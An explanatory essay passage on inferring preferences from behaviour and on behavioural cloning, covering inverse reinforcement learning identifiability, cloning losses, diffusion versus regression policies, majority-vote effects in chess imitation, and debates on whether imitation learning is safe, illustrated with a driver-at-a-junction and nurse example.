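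Manski works out the best offer for two kinds of preference and three kinds of belief. The selfish proposer wants as much money as possible, and the fair one cares equally about both players' payoffs, which Manski represents by multiplying them together. With 12 dollars to divide, his formulas give these offers:

| What the proposer believes about acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
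| The chance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | 3 | 6 |
| The chance rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half | 6 | 6 |
| The chance rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for the whole sum | 6 | 8 |

Four of the six types offer 6 dollars, so an observer who sees that offer cannot tell whether the proposer is fair. In the middle row, an observer cannot tell the two kinds of proposer apart.

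His other example is even closer to the nurse who does not know about veins. Economists who study why young people stay in school must make assumptions about what those young people expect to earn. Suppose young people do not consider their own ability when they estimate what schooling would earn them, but a researcher assumes that they do. Manski showed in earlier work that the researcher may then wrongly conclude that young people do not care about the financial return.

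Economists usually avoid the ambiguity by assuming *rational expectations*, that is, that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this assumption often "implausible in the extreme". Labour economists disagree about what a degree is worth, and a student trying to work it out faces the same shortage of data. Similarly, if kidney specialists lack good data on how much a blood draw raises the risk of a failed fistula, an observer should not assume that every nurse knows the figure. Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with records of their choices.

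Rawat and Rust show that a person's behaviour gives too little information to determine her beliefs. Her beliefs include a probability for every situation that might follow each action in each situation. With 10 situations and 5 actions, that is 10 × 10 × 5 = 500 probabilities, while her policy supplies only 40 independent numbers. An observer who already knew all her rewards would still have too little information. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without building a model of the environment, have the same problem. According to Rawat and Rust, they implicitly assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened in the records as what the person expected to happen.

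Sometimes the rewards are obvious enough that an observer can assume them and infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By also restricting the form that beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning. They attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. This works in tennis because hardly anyone doubts that the players want to win. At the junction, the observer is trying to find out how much the driver minds the ending, so it can't start by assuming the answer.

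### Simple explanations can still be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the simplest combination of wishes and mistakes that fits a person's behaviour is not usually the true one.

They call whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour her *planner*, which includes her foresight, her reasoning and all her biases. An explanation of her behaviour is then a planner p and a reward function R that together produce her policy π, so that p(R) = π. They start by observing that every reward function belongs to some such pair, because for any R there is a planner that ignores rewards and outputs π.

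Without any assumption about the demonstrator's planner, a machine built to serve her cannot guard against bad outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Watching her in more environments may not help, because a planner can behave differently in each one.

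They then ask whether simplicity would narrow the choice. Their measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Take a driver who always goes left at the junction. A sensible explanation is that she dislikes the loss and plans well enough to avoid it. But these explanations fit too:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner makes her go left whatever her rewards are.
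- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does, and she considers only the next step.
- She gets −1 for doing exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three strange pairs are nearly as short as the shortest possible explanation, in any programming language that can express the following steps briefly. The shortest program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only one more instruction to combine them into the policy, and a few more to build any of the strange pairs from that policy.

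If a sensible explanation (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), which combines the opposite reward with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The driver might love the −10 and be so bad at planning that she always avoids it. This explanation adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so preferring simpler programs hardly helps to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

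Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the strange ones, because a full account of someone's biases would have to include many details. For example, people who first think of an irrelevant number will pay more or less for goods depending on that number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person. No one has yet found a simple rule for separating wishes from errors.

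This part of their case is weaker, and they state it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, so the shortest explanation that produces it could still be long. A sensible account of the driver's wishes, foresight and habits might generate her whole policy more compactly than a list of everything she does. Even then, the strange explanations and the mirror image would be only slightly longer, so a preference for short programs would favour the sensible one only slightly.

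Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these cannot come from the observations alone. They point out that people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so people must share some such assumptions.

The main reply is that modest assumptions may be enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) observes that the strange solutions arise partly because the planner can behave arbitrarily in each environment. Requiring it to work consistently across environments removes some of them, but it does not rule out a perfectly perverse planner with reward −R, which behaves identically to a perfect planner with reward R in every environment. The paper therefore also assumes a weaker version of Boltzmann rationality,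 in which people on the whole act for their own rewards rather than against them. The resulting method can estimate biases and rewards together, though the paper claims only that it "does not obviously fail" because of the impossibility result.

These assumptions are reasonable for most people, but they do not reveal a reward that had no effect on behaviour, such as the two-step driver's z on a road without an exit. They could, however, help a learner discover the driver's horizon. The learner might already know that one of two roads ends in −10 and that the driver does not prefer either turn for its own sake. If she splits her journeys evenly there too, the learner can infer that she is not taking the ending into account. It would then stop treating even splits elsewhere as proof that the roads are equally good.

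### Inferring how far ahead someone looks

Several researchers have tried to infer a person's limits and preferences at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two 2015 papers by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, which use Bayesian inference to identify both what a person wants and weaknesses such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. They also mention Hula and colleagues, who inferred how deeply and how impulsively people plan in simple economic games.

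Suppose a learner in the junction example jointly infers the driver's horizon and the value of z. It considers horizons of two and three steps and values of −10 and 0, and gives each of the four combinations a prior probability of one quarter. It assumes that the driver is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and it knows every other reward. It then sees 100 journeys, 50 in each direction, on the road without an exit.

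| Horizon | z | Probability before | Probability after 100 journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | −10 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Two steps | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Three steps | −10 | 1/4 | Almost 0 |
| Three steps | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The record rules out only the possibility that the driver sees the loss and ignores it. The probability of the −10 falls from a half to a third and stays there however many more even splits the learner sees. The learner's belief has moved slightly in the wrong direction, but a passenger's warning could easily correct it.

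With the toll exit, the same learner can work out both unknowns. If the driver pays on all 50 of her right-hand journeys, the payments favour −10 over 0 by more than 10²⁸ to 1. The even split at the junction then shows that she did not plan for the toll, because a driver with a three-step horizon would value the right-hand route at 1 and the left at 2, and would go right only 27% of the time. The split favours the two-step horizon by about 160,000 to 1.

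However, this result depends on the learner knowing that turning right brings no reward in itself. A three-step driver who gets a reward of 1 from turning right would split her journeys evenly and pay the toll, just like the two-step driver. If the learner allows for that possibility, its choice between the explanations depends on how plausible it considered each beforehand.

Rawat and Rust cite work by Yao and colleagues showing that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount factors. At the junction, a driver who looked three steps ahead would almost always avoid the right-hand road without an exit, so her choices would provide information missing from the two-step driver's. But if every driver in the records looks only two steps ahead, combining their journeys adds no information about the third step.

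*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets foresight vary with the situation. It extends adversarial IRL by training several policies that share one reward function and differ only in how many steps they consider explicitly. Each human decision is modeled as a mixture of these policies, with weights that depend on the situation. More weight on the deeper policies suggests that the person is planning further ahead. A model with a single fixed horizon could not represent a driver who looks two steps ahead on a quiet road and five on a dangerous one.

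The method has to assume part of the division between immediate reward and future value instead of discovering all of it. It does this by requiring all the policies to use the same unshaped reward, which rules out potential shaping. Its short-sighted policies also take account of what happens beyond their horizon, because each has a *critic*, a learned estimate of the value of everything after the steps it considers.

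This realistically describes someone who has learned from past results which roads tend to end badly, and it resembles the models of board-game players. It fits the driver at the junction less well. If the critic's estimates include the −10, even the shallowest policy will avoid the right-hand road, and an even split will again look like evidence that the road is harmless or that she enjoys turning right. A nurse who never hears what happened to her patients' veins cannot have learned such an estimate, so including one in a model of her would lead to the same mistake about her choice of arm.

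## What behavioural cloning does with arbitrary choices

Behavioural cloning never estimates a reward, so it cannot produce a false conclusion about the end of the right-hand road. But the trained policy, or *clone*, still has to turn left or right at the junction, and nothing in its training favours the left.

### The cloning loss

To train a clone, engineers adjust it until it predicts the recorded actions well. They measure its predictions with a *loss*, which is lower for better predictions. For a choice between separate options, such as left and right, the usual loss is

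L = −(average of ln π(a|s) over the recorded steps)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the clone gives the action the demonstrator took. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) explains that cloning treats each pair of situation and action as an independent example and measures only how far the learner departs from the expert at that step. In a drive of a thousand steps, the turn at the junction therefore has a thousandth of the weight in the loss, the same as any step on a straight road.

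With unlimited records, the loss has two parts. One is the entropy of the demonstrator's own choices, which no clone can reduce. At the junction it is ln 2, or about 0.69. The other is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the clone's probabilities are from hers and is 0 only when they match. If the clone goes left with probability q, the divergence is

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/q) + 0.5 ln(0.5/(1 − q))

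Swapping q and 1 − q leaves D unchanged, so an error towards the good road gives the same D as an equal error towards the bad one.

| Clone's share of left turns | Divergence from the demonstrator | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.02 | −4 |
| 50% | 0 | −3 |
| 60% | 0.02 | −2 |
| 99% | 1.61 | 1.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 2 |

More training would bring both the 40% clone and the 60% clone to an average of −3, which improves one and harms the other. The clone that always avoids the bad road has the worst possible loss, because it assigns zero probability to turns that the demonstrator made.

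These formulas don't include the rewards, so this driver's clone would be the same if the right-hand road ended in a reward of −1,000. Gawas and colleagues also describe a *regret* loss, which measures how much worse the learner's decision is than the expert's. A loss of this kind would distinguish the 40% clone from the 60% clone, but calculating it requires knowing the reward for each route, which the recordings don't include.

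A perfect clone avoids the bad road at every junction on one journey in eight if there are three such junctions, and on about one in a thousand if there are ten. The arithmetic is similar in a common objection to imitation that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) recall in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*: a model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 steps. Better copying would reduce those mistakes, but it would not help at the junctions, where the clone already copies the demonstrator perfectly and the demonstrator takes the bad road just as often.

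In robotics, a low loss predicts success poorly even on tasks with no hidden consequences. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, saved many versions of each policy during training and tested each in a simulator. The version with the lowest loss on a separate set of demonstrations performed 10% to 100% worse than the best version. Arbitrary choices need not be the cause, since a small error in gripper position can also make a task fail while barely changing the loss.

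### From probabilities to actions

Once the clone has learned that the driver goes left half the time, engineers still have to decide how it should use that probability.

It can *sample*, choosing at random in the learned proportions. This reproduces the driver's mixture and her average of −3. Sampling needs some care when a choice takes time to carry out, because a car that chose left or right at random ten times a second would weave between the two roads.

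The clone can instead take the most likely action every time. If the record contains 51 left turns and 49 right turns, the clone always goes left and gets 2. If the counts are reversed, it always goes right and gets −8. If a driver is equally likely to turn either way, only about 8% of records of 100 journeys will contain an exact tie. In the other 92%, the clone always turns the same way, and that direction is due to chance. A slight habit also leads the clone to turn the same way every time. A driver who turns right 55% of the time averages −3.5, but her clone would get −8. A clone of the passers-by who chose between identical stockings would take the far-right pair every time, although only 40% of them did.

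When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, engineers often train the clone to predict one number and penalise the square of its error. The best prediction is then the average of the recorded actions. Suppose half of all drivers steer round an obstacle at −1 (left) and half at +1 (right). A clone that steers at a has an average squared error of

0.5(a + 1)² + 0.5(a − 1)² = a² + 1

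The average error is lowest at a = 0, which means driving straight into the obstacle, where it is 1. Steering left or right, as every driver did, has an average error of 2.

Taking the most likely action also reduces variety when many copies of the clone are on the road. A thousand demonstrators, each making one journey, may make different arbitrary choices, while a thousand copies of a single clone will all make the same choice in the same situation.

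| Who makes the 1,000 journeys | How many turn right | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Different people who each pick at random | Almost always 450 to 550 | −3,500 to −2,500 |
| Copies that sample independently | Almost always 450 to 550 | −3,500 to −2,500 |
| Copies that take the likeliest action | None or all | 2,000 or −8,000 |

If each direction is equally likely to be the majority choice, the expected total before training is −3,000 in every row. But people's arbitrary choices partly cancel out, while copies of one machine all make the same choice. In the blood-drawing example, nurses who use either arm leave some patients' non-dominant arms alone by luck. The copies might use the non-dominant arm of every patient in every hospital that bought the machine. Those hospitals would then have no untouched non-dominant arms to compare with the damaged ones, so the harm might also be harder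 to notice.

### Robots that learn from several people

Engineers have long known that mixed demonstrations make it harder for robots to learn. Mandlekar and colleagues recorded people controlling simulated robot arms remotely. In one task, the arm had to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Plain behavioural cloning succeeded in 78.7% of attempts after learning from 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator, but in only 52.7% after 300 demonstrations by six operators. A version with a memory of earlier steps fell only from 84.0% to 78.0%. Memory might help because the arm's recent movements indicate which strategy is already under way.

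The six operators differed in skill as well as style, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of arbitrary choices alone. Adding 100 demonstrations by the two least experienced operators to 100 by the two most experienced reduced the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of cloning with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%.

One of their tests resembles the two-route junction. From each of 100 starting positions, an operator recorded one demonstration that put a can in the right bin and one that tossed it outside. A policy that copied these records perfectly would succeed half the time. At their best during training, plain cloning succeeded 64% of the time and cloning with memory 70%. With 200 successful demonstrations, the same methods had reached 95.3% and 100%. The operator tossed the can outside on purpose, but the cloning loss treats deliberate failures, mistakes and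 arbitrary choices alike. *AWLS* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated robot hand. Trained on expert demonstrations mixed with noisy versions that succeeded less than 20% of the time, behavioural cloning produced both kinds of movement.

Demonstrations can also conflict when people follow the same plan. In *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026), a robot's success rate at placing and stacking objects fell from 48.6% to 22.2% when the training data came from several operators instead of one. The researchers had kept only every third step of the recordings, and they attribute the drop to differences in the operators' speeds, pauses and styles.

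Some variety is useful because it prepares the robot for more situations. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) compared five levels of variety in the shape of the demonstrated movements and found that more variety helped only up to a point, which depended on the task and the model. Beyond that point, the robot might carry out the wrong strategy or blend two incompatible ones. Consistency was more valuable in larger sets of demonstrations because they already covered many starting positions.

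### Two ways round a block

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that seemed to solve the problem of averaging. It trains a network to remove noise from recorded actions. To act, the robot starts with random numbers and refines them over many steps into a short sequence of movements. Different random numbers can lead to different strategies, and because the robot plans several movements at once, it can follow one strategy instead of switching between them.

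The best-known test used by Chi and colleagues is Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can sometimes go round the block on either side. From one starting position they show, their policy chose each side about equally often and committed to its choice on each attempt. Two older methods favoured one side, and a third kept failing to commit. On a real robot, their policy succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 20% and 0% for the best versions of two older methods. Across 15 tasks, its success rate was 46.9% higher on average.

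Many researchers concluded that the method worked so well because it could represent several strategies. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks using flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies. They trained the same networks either to generate a range of actions or to predict a single action by regression. Regression did about as well on most tasks, including Push-T. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly those needing great precision. Pan and colleagues think earlier comparisons were misleading because the generative policies had better networks.

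Another test replaced the flow policy's randomly chosen action with the average of 64 such actions. If the policy had learned to go both left and right from the same position, the average would have sent it into the block.

| Task | Success with random choices | Success with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen (several household jobs in any order) | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang (assembling a frame and hanging a tool) | 80% | 76% |

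Success barely fell, so the policy had apparently learned one strategy for each exact situation. Pan and colleagues also removed any remaining variety by collecting new demonstrations from a trained policy that always made the same choice. Flow still beat regression on these, by 72% to 64%, but its lead had been larger on the human demonstrations, at 78% to 58%. Variety therefore can't explain all of flow's advantage, though it may explain a good part of it.

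They attribute the missing variety to sparse data. A robot's sensors record so much detail that no two situations are quite the same, and the data rarely contain two different actions for nearly identical situations. A clone can then fit every recorded action by switching strategy when some detail changes. At the junction, it might learn to turn left when there is a shadow on the road and right when there isn't, although the driver never noticed the shadow. This clone never averages the two turns, but all copies of it that arrive under the same light will turn the same way.

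Later work mostly supports Pan and colleagues. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) looked for situations with several demonstrated actions in standard simulated benchmarks and found few. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) matched generative policies in simulation and on real robots by using regression with better assumptions about how recorded actions scatter around the prediction. But averaging can still fail when people act differently in the same situation. In Pan and colleagues' own illustration of this case, regression predicts an action in between the demonstrated ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a cup that people grasp by either the handle or the rim, where a robot using the average of the two grasps may fail to grip the cup.

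Generative policies do not reliably keep both strategies either. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained standard diffusion policies on demonstrations divided evenly between strategies. The policies used one strategy 97.6% of the time in Push-T, 96.7% in a block-stacking task and 95.6% when placing bread. In two tasks with four strategies, one strategy never appeared. The researchers identified the favoured strategy separately for each training run, so different runs may have favoured different strategies. In two tasks that a real humanoid robot could do with either hand, the trained robot used the same hand on every attempt.

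*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) traces this to how engineers prepare the data. They cut each recording into overlapping pieces and pair every observation with the single sequence of actions that followed it. A powerful enough network nearly memorises these pairs, so it produces one action for each observation. This fits Pan and colleagues' explanation and means sampling may not prevent a thousand copies of the network from making the same choice.

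It usually makes no difference which side of the block the robot prefers, because these benchmarks measure whether it finishes the task, and both sides lead to the target. *MARS Policy* (2026), subtitled "Multimodality Only When It Matters", treats variety as mattering when the demonstrations contain several strategies, whether or not their long-run values differ. Its policy adds randomness only in those situations, and its average success rate was 16.67% higher than that of a flow policy. Pan and colleagues argue that a robot needs only one effective action in each situation, not the expert's whole range. That is true of Push-T, but at the two-route junction both turns look effective for two steps, so an engineer who tested the clone for only two steps would accept a policy that always went right.

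### When training misses a choice that the data contain

A clone may also choose at random even when the records show the right choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with language models, which learn to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) much as a clone learns to predict the next action. Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central point. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one arm and a shuffled list of all the links, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

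Only the first step is difficult. After that, each point has a single link leading outwards, so the model can look up the next point in the list. To choose the right arm, it could start at the goal and trace the links back to the centre.

The models did not learn to do this. During training, the model sees the correct path up to each point before predicting the next step, so it can get every step but the first right by looking up a link. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first step can still train it to trace the path back, and training rewards it there only if every part of the calculation is right. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), the crucial early decision "receives insufficient gradient signal".

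The models fitted as many as 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than guessing. They found the goal about half the time with two arms and about a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers started a model on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

With two arms, such a model behaves just like a perfect clone of the two-step driver, picking a road at random and then following it without a mistake. On new examples, both have a loss of about 0.69 at the first step and almost zero afterwards, so an engineer who sees only the loss cannot tell whether the model failed to learn the first choice or the demonstrator made it arbitrarily.

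Bachmann and Nagarajan's models solved the task when they learned to write the path backwards from the goal, because every step was then a simple lookup. Hiding the correct path during training also worked on some of the easier graphs. But neither change would help at the junction, because the driver's turns do not depend on what lies at the end of either road.

According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the failure led to a debate about whether predicting the next token can teach planning at all. The experiment addresses a narrower question. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that other researchers have made difficult multi-step tasks learnable by putting the intermediate steps before the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can trace the path back to the centre before choosing an arm.

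### What a majority vote can correct

Taking the likeliest action can make a clone better than everyone it learned from, though it has looked risky so far. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict moves using only online chess games by players below a certain rating. They varied the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the likeliest move.

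| Highest player rating in the training data | Model's rating near temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear improvement on 1500 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator in their setting, because the clone's average reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards. Always choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote, so it picks the good move when weak players often find it and otherwise blunder in different ways. In the games they analysed, a low temperature, which favours the most likely moves, increased the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with most of the improvement in a few positions.

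Suppose a route has two junctions, and at each one going left scores 2 and going right scores −8. Ann knows this only about the first junction, and Ben only about the second. Each always goes left at the junction they know and picks at random at the other, so each averages 2 − 3 = −1. A clone trained equally on both learns to go left 75% of the time at each junction. If it samples its actions from these probabilities, it also averages −1. If it always takes the most likely action, it goes left both times and scores 4.

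At a third junction that neither of them knows, the vote is tied. Zhang and colleagues define the likeliest-action rule so that it splits evenly between tied options, which brings the clone back to −3. In a real record, chance or habit would decide which option has the majority. Voting removes errors that different people make independently, as long as the better option still has a majority. It doesn't help when nobody's choice depends on how the road ends, and it makes the result worse when everyone has the same bad habit.

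Zhang and colleagues think a lack of variety explains why the third model did not improve. In positions that occurred often, stronger players' moves varied less, so a vote had fewer individual errors to remove. They also say their results show errors cancelling out, not a model finding solutions that a human expert could not. If all Go professionals overlook the same strong move, a vote among them will not select it.

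### Imitators that cannot match everything

People sometimes recommend imitation as a safe way to build powerful AI. *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano on Arbital, considers a machine that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The main attraction of such a machine is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which seems to rule out most catastrophes. Christiano takes the idea seriously but thinks it has a major flaw, because a machine usually can't match everything a person does.

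In his example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can knock them over almost exactly as she does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates her best by failing every time, because she never takes ten seconds to stack the blocks.

The result is the same if fast stacking, slow stacking and failing count as three separate actions in the cloning loss. Suppose the robot can give fast stacking only a tiny fixed probability and must divide the rest between slow stacking and failing. The loss includes −0.05 ln π(fail) but has no term for slow stacking, since that action never appears in the records. The loss is therefore lowest when all the remaining probability goes to failing.

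A similar mismatch would turn an arbitrary choice into a bad one. Suppose the clone's car can turn right exactly as the driver does, but can only get round the left-hand corner by stopping and reversing, which the driver never does. The clone matches her most closely by turning right every time. It scores −8 on every journey, while the driver averages −3 and a clumsy left turn would have scored almost 2.

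Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays, gives an example from a video game. A classifier learns to tell a human player from a machine, and the machine learns to fool it. If only the human can collect a certain star, the classifier may learn that whoever collects stars is human. The machine might then score very few points because it keeps trying to get stars, even if it could otherwise score as well as the human. Christiano suggests that the human stop collecting stars and play in a way the machine can copy.

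How much this matters depends on how the engineers measure similarity. A loss that compared only the positions of the blocks, and not the time taken, would count slow stacking as a close copy. Christiano accepts that engineers can still train imitators. He objects that the result depends on how a system approximates a goal it cannot reach, so the system is no longer guaranteed to do only what its user would do.

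In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend the narrower claim that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept its extinction. A system that did both would be imitating people very poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well. They contrast imitators with systems that learn to plan over the long term, which engineers train to be as competent as possible rather than to resemble people.

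Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. One comes from the forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, which suggested that an imitator might copy human planning without its limits. They reply that ordinary human planning looks nothing like perfect planning, so a system clever enough to be dangerous should be able to tell them apart. At the junction, the records would indeed correct a clone that looked three steps ahead with the driver's true rewards, since it would almost never turn right, whereas she does so half the time. But the correction would make the clone imitate her more closely and drive worse, reducing its average from almost 2 to −3.

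Christiano's example does not refute Cohen and Hutter. The robot that always knocks over the blocks is doing something its user does one time in twenty, and knocking over blocks is far less dangerous than taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter's defence assumes that the imitator copies people well, which Christiano doubts, but an imitator that copies people badly can be useless without being dangerous.

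Neither argument makes it safe to copy arbitrary choices on a large scale. A single clone that turns right at the junction does something the driver might well have done. If a thousand drivers like her each picked a road at random, the chance that they would all turn right is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, but a thousand copies of one clone could easily do it.

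## Whether variation between demonstrations shows what matters

A clone that always takes the most likely action discards the variation in its demonstrations, but some robotics researchers use that variation as evidence. If a person does one part of a task almost identically every time but varies another, she probably has a reason to be careful about the first. On this view, demonstrations show which choices matter even if nobody records what happened later.

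### Controlling what affects the result

The idea comes from research on human movement. Someone who puts a cup on a shelf a hundred times will almost always succeed, but her elbow will take a slightly different path each time. Todorov and Jordan explain this pattern in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*. According to their principle, the best way to control a movement is to correct a deviation from the usual path only if it interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort without helping the task, and it can introduce new errors because the noise in human muscles grows with the strength of the command.

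They call a deviation *redundant* if it leaves the future cost unchanged. The future cost J(x) is the total cost a person can expect from situation x onwards if she acts as well as possible, so it is the long-run value with its sign reversed. For a broad class of movement problems, the best command is

u = −Z⁻¹Bᵀ∇J(x)

Here ∇J(x) is the slope of the future cost, B describes how commands move the body, and Z accounts for effort and noise. The command pushes the body towards lower future cost, and harder where the slope is steeper. Where the slope is zero there is no push, so random disturbances build up and the movement varies.

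In one of their simulations, two points start 20 cm apart and have to stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. The stopping place varied a lot between attempts, but the points always stopped close together. In another, a point passes through two targets on its way to a third. Its path varied least at the targets, and shrinking one target reduced the variation there. The companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), includes an experiment whose results closely matched this prediction.

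### Turning variation into weights

Todorov and Jordan start from what matters and predict what will vary. Calinon, Bruno and Caldwell (2014), in *A Task-Parameterized Probabilistic Model with Minimal Intervention Control*, work in the other direction. Their robot minimises the sum, over all steps, of

(x̂ − x)ᵀQ(x̂ − x) + uᵀRu

The demonstrations give a reference position x̂ for each step. The robot's position is x, its command is u, and R is the penalty on effort. The weight matrix Q is the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies across demonstrations and how the measurements vary together. For a single measurement, the weight is 1 divided by the variance.

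The researchers guided a robot arm by hand through ten demonstrations of moving a conical peg from one holder to another, with one or both holders in new places. They used six for training and four for testing. The robot could extrapolate to holder positions far from those in training, and it mainly corrected its movement in the directions in which the demonstrations had varied least.

A similar robot might learn to draw blood by watching films of a ward's nurses. Suppose the nurses use the patient's left and right arms equally often, the two puncture sites are 60 cm apart, and every nurse lines up a paper towel with the patient's elbow out of custom.

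| Position the robot measures | Standard deviation | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle, across the vein | 0.1 cm | 0.01 | 100 |
| Edge of the paper towel | 1 cm | 1 | 1 |
| Tray on the bedside table | 10 cm | 100 | 0.01 |
| Puncture site, from one arm to the other | 30 cm | 900 | 0.001 |

The rule weights the needle and the tray correctly. The penalty for missing the vein by 1 cm is 1² × 100 = 100, while the penalty for moving the tray by 1 cm is only 0.01. But the rule gives the choice of arm the lowest weight, even when that choice matters because the patient may one day need a fistula. The average puncture site lies halfway between the arms, 30 cm from each, so the penalty is 30²/900 = 1 for either arm and the rule favors neither. Moving the towel by 3 cm carries a penalty of 9, although nobody would be worse off.

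A more flexible model could represent the two arms as separate clusters. The robot would then no longer aim at the patient's lap and would place the needle accurately in either arm, but it would still act as if the choice of arm didn't matter. If every nurse on the ward used the right arm out of habit, the rule would make the right arm essential. Using only that arm would protect the non-dominant arm of right-handed patients but damage the non-dominant arm of left-handed patients.

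The two-route junction gives the same result. If left counts as −1 and right as +1, and a driver goes left with probability p, the variance of her choice is 4p(1 − p). The variance is highest at an even split, so the rule gives the decisive turn the smallest weight a two-way choice can have. A driver who goes left 99% of the time gives the turn about 25 times as much weight, whether she is avoiding the −10 or following a habit. In the earlier four-way table, the rule infers the column from the row. It would also treat the position of identical pairs of stockings as slightly important, because shoppers favour the right.

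### What the demonstrator has to know

Variation shows what matters only if the demonstrator knows which differences affect the result and acts on that knowledge. Todorov and Jordan's ideal controller does so by definition, because J(x) includes every future cost. The two-step driver applies the same principle to her own estimate of the future cost. That estimate is the same for both roads, so she sees nothing to correct.

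This assumption is reasonable for many physical skills. A nurse who misses the vein finds out within seconds and can adjust her aim, so over the years her needle placement becomes more consistent where accuracy matters. She gets no such feedback on her choice of arm. Calinon and colleagues also assume the task is complete when the movement ends, and they let the robot relax at that point. This is true of moving a peg, but some effects of a blood draw appear much later.

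The rule also works only if the demonstrator can control what she cares about. A trainee whose needle strays by 0.5 cm has a variance of 0.25, so the rule gives her accuracy a weight of 4 instead of 100, although accuracy matters just as much to her patients. Conversely, a measurement may hardly vary because nothing disturbed it during filming, and the rule then gives it a large weight whether or not it matters.

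### Replaying a language model

This rule is hard to check on people, because nobody can return a person to exactly the same situation to choose again. Researchers can do this with a language model. They can also read the probability of each possible next token and check the final answer against a known solution, so they can measure how much a choice varies and how it affects the answer.

The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, for example to a maths problem. The researchers cut the text at some token or sentence and have the model complete it many times from there. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the share of completions with the right answer estimates the long-run value of that point. Repeating this at a later cut shows how much the text in between changed the chance of a right answer.

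The usual measure of variation is the entropy of the next token, which is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. These invented examples show that entropy and consequences can differ:

| Possible next tokens | Entropy | Success after each token | Change when the model writes the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" (50%) or "Thus" (50%) | 0.69 | 70% and 70% | 0 |
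| "add" (50%) or "multiply" (50%) | 0.69 | 90% and 10% | 40 points |
| "9" (98%) or "8" (2%) | 0.10 | 90% and 10% | 1.6 points |

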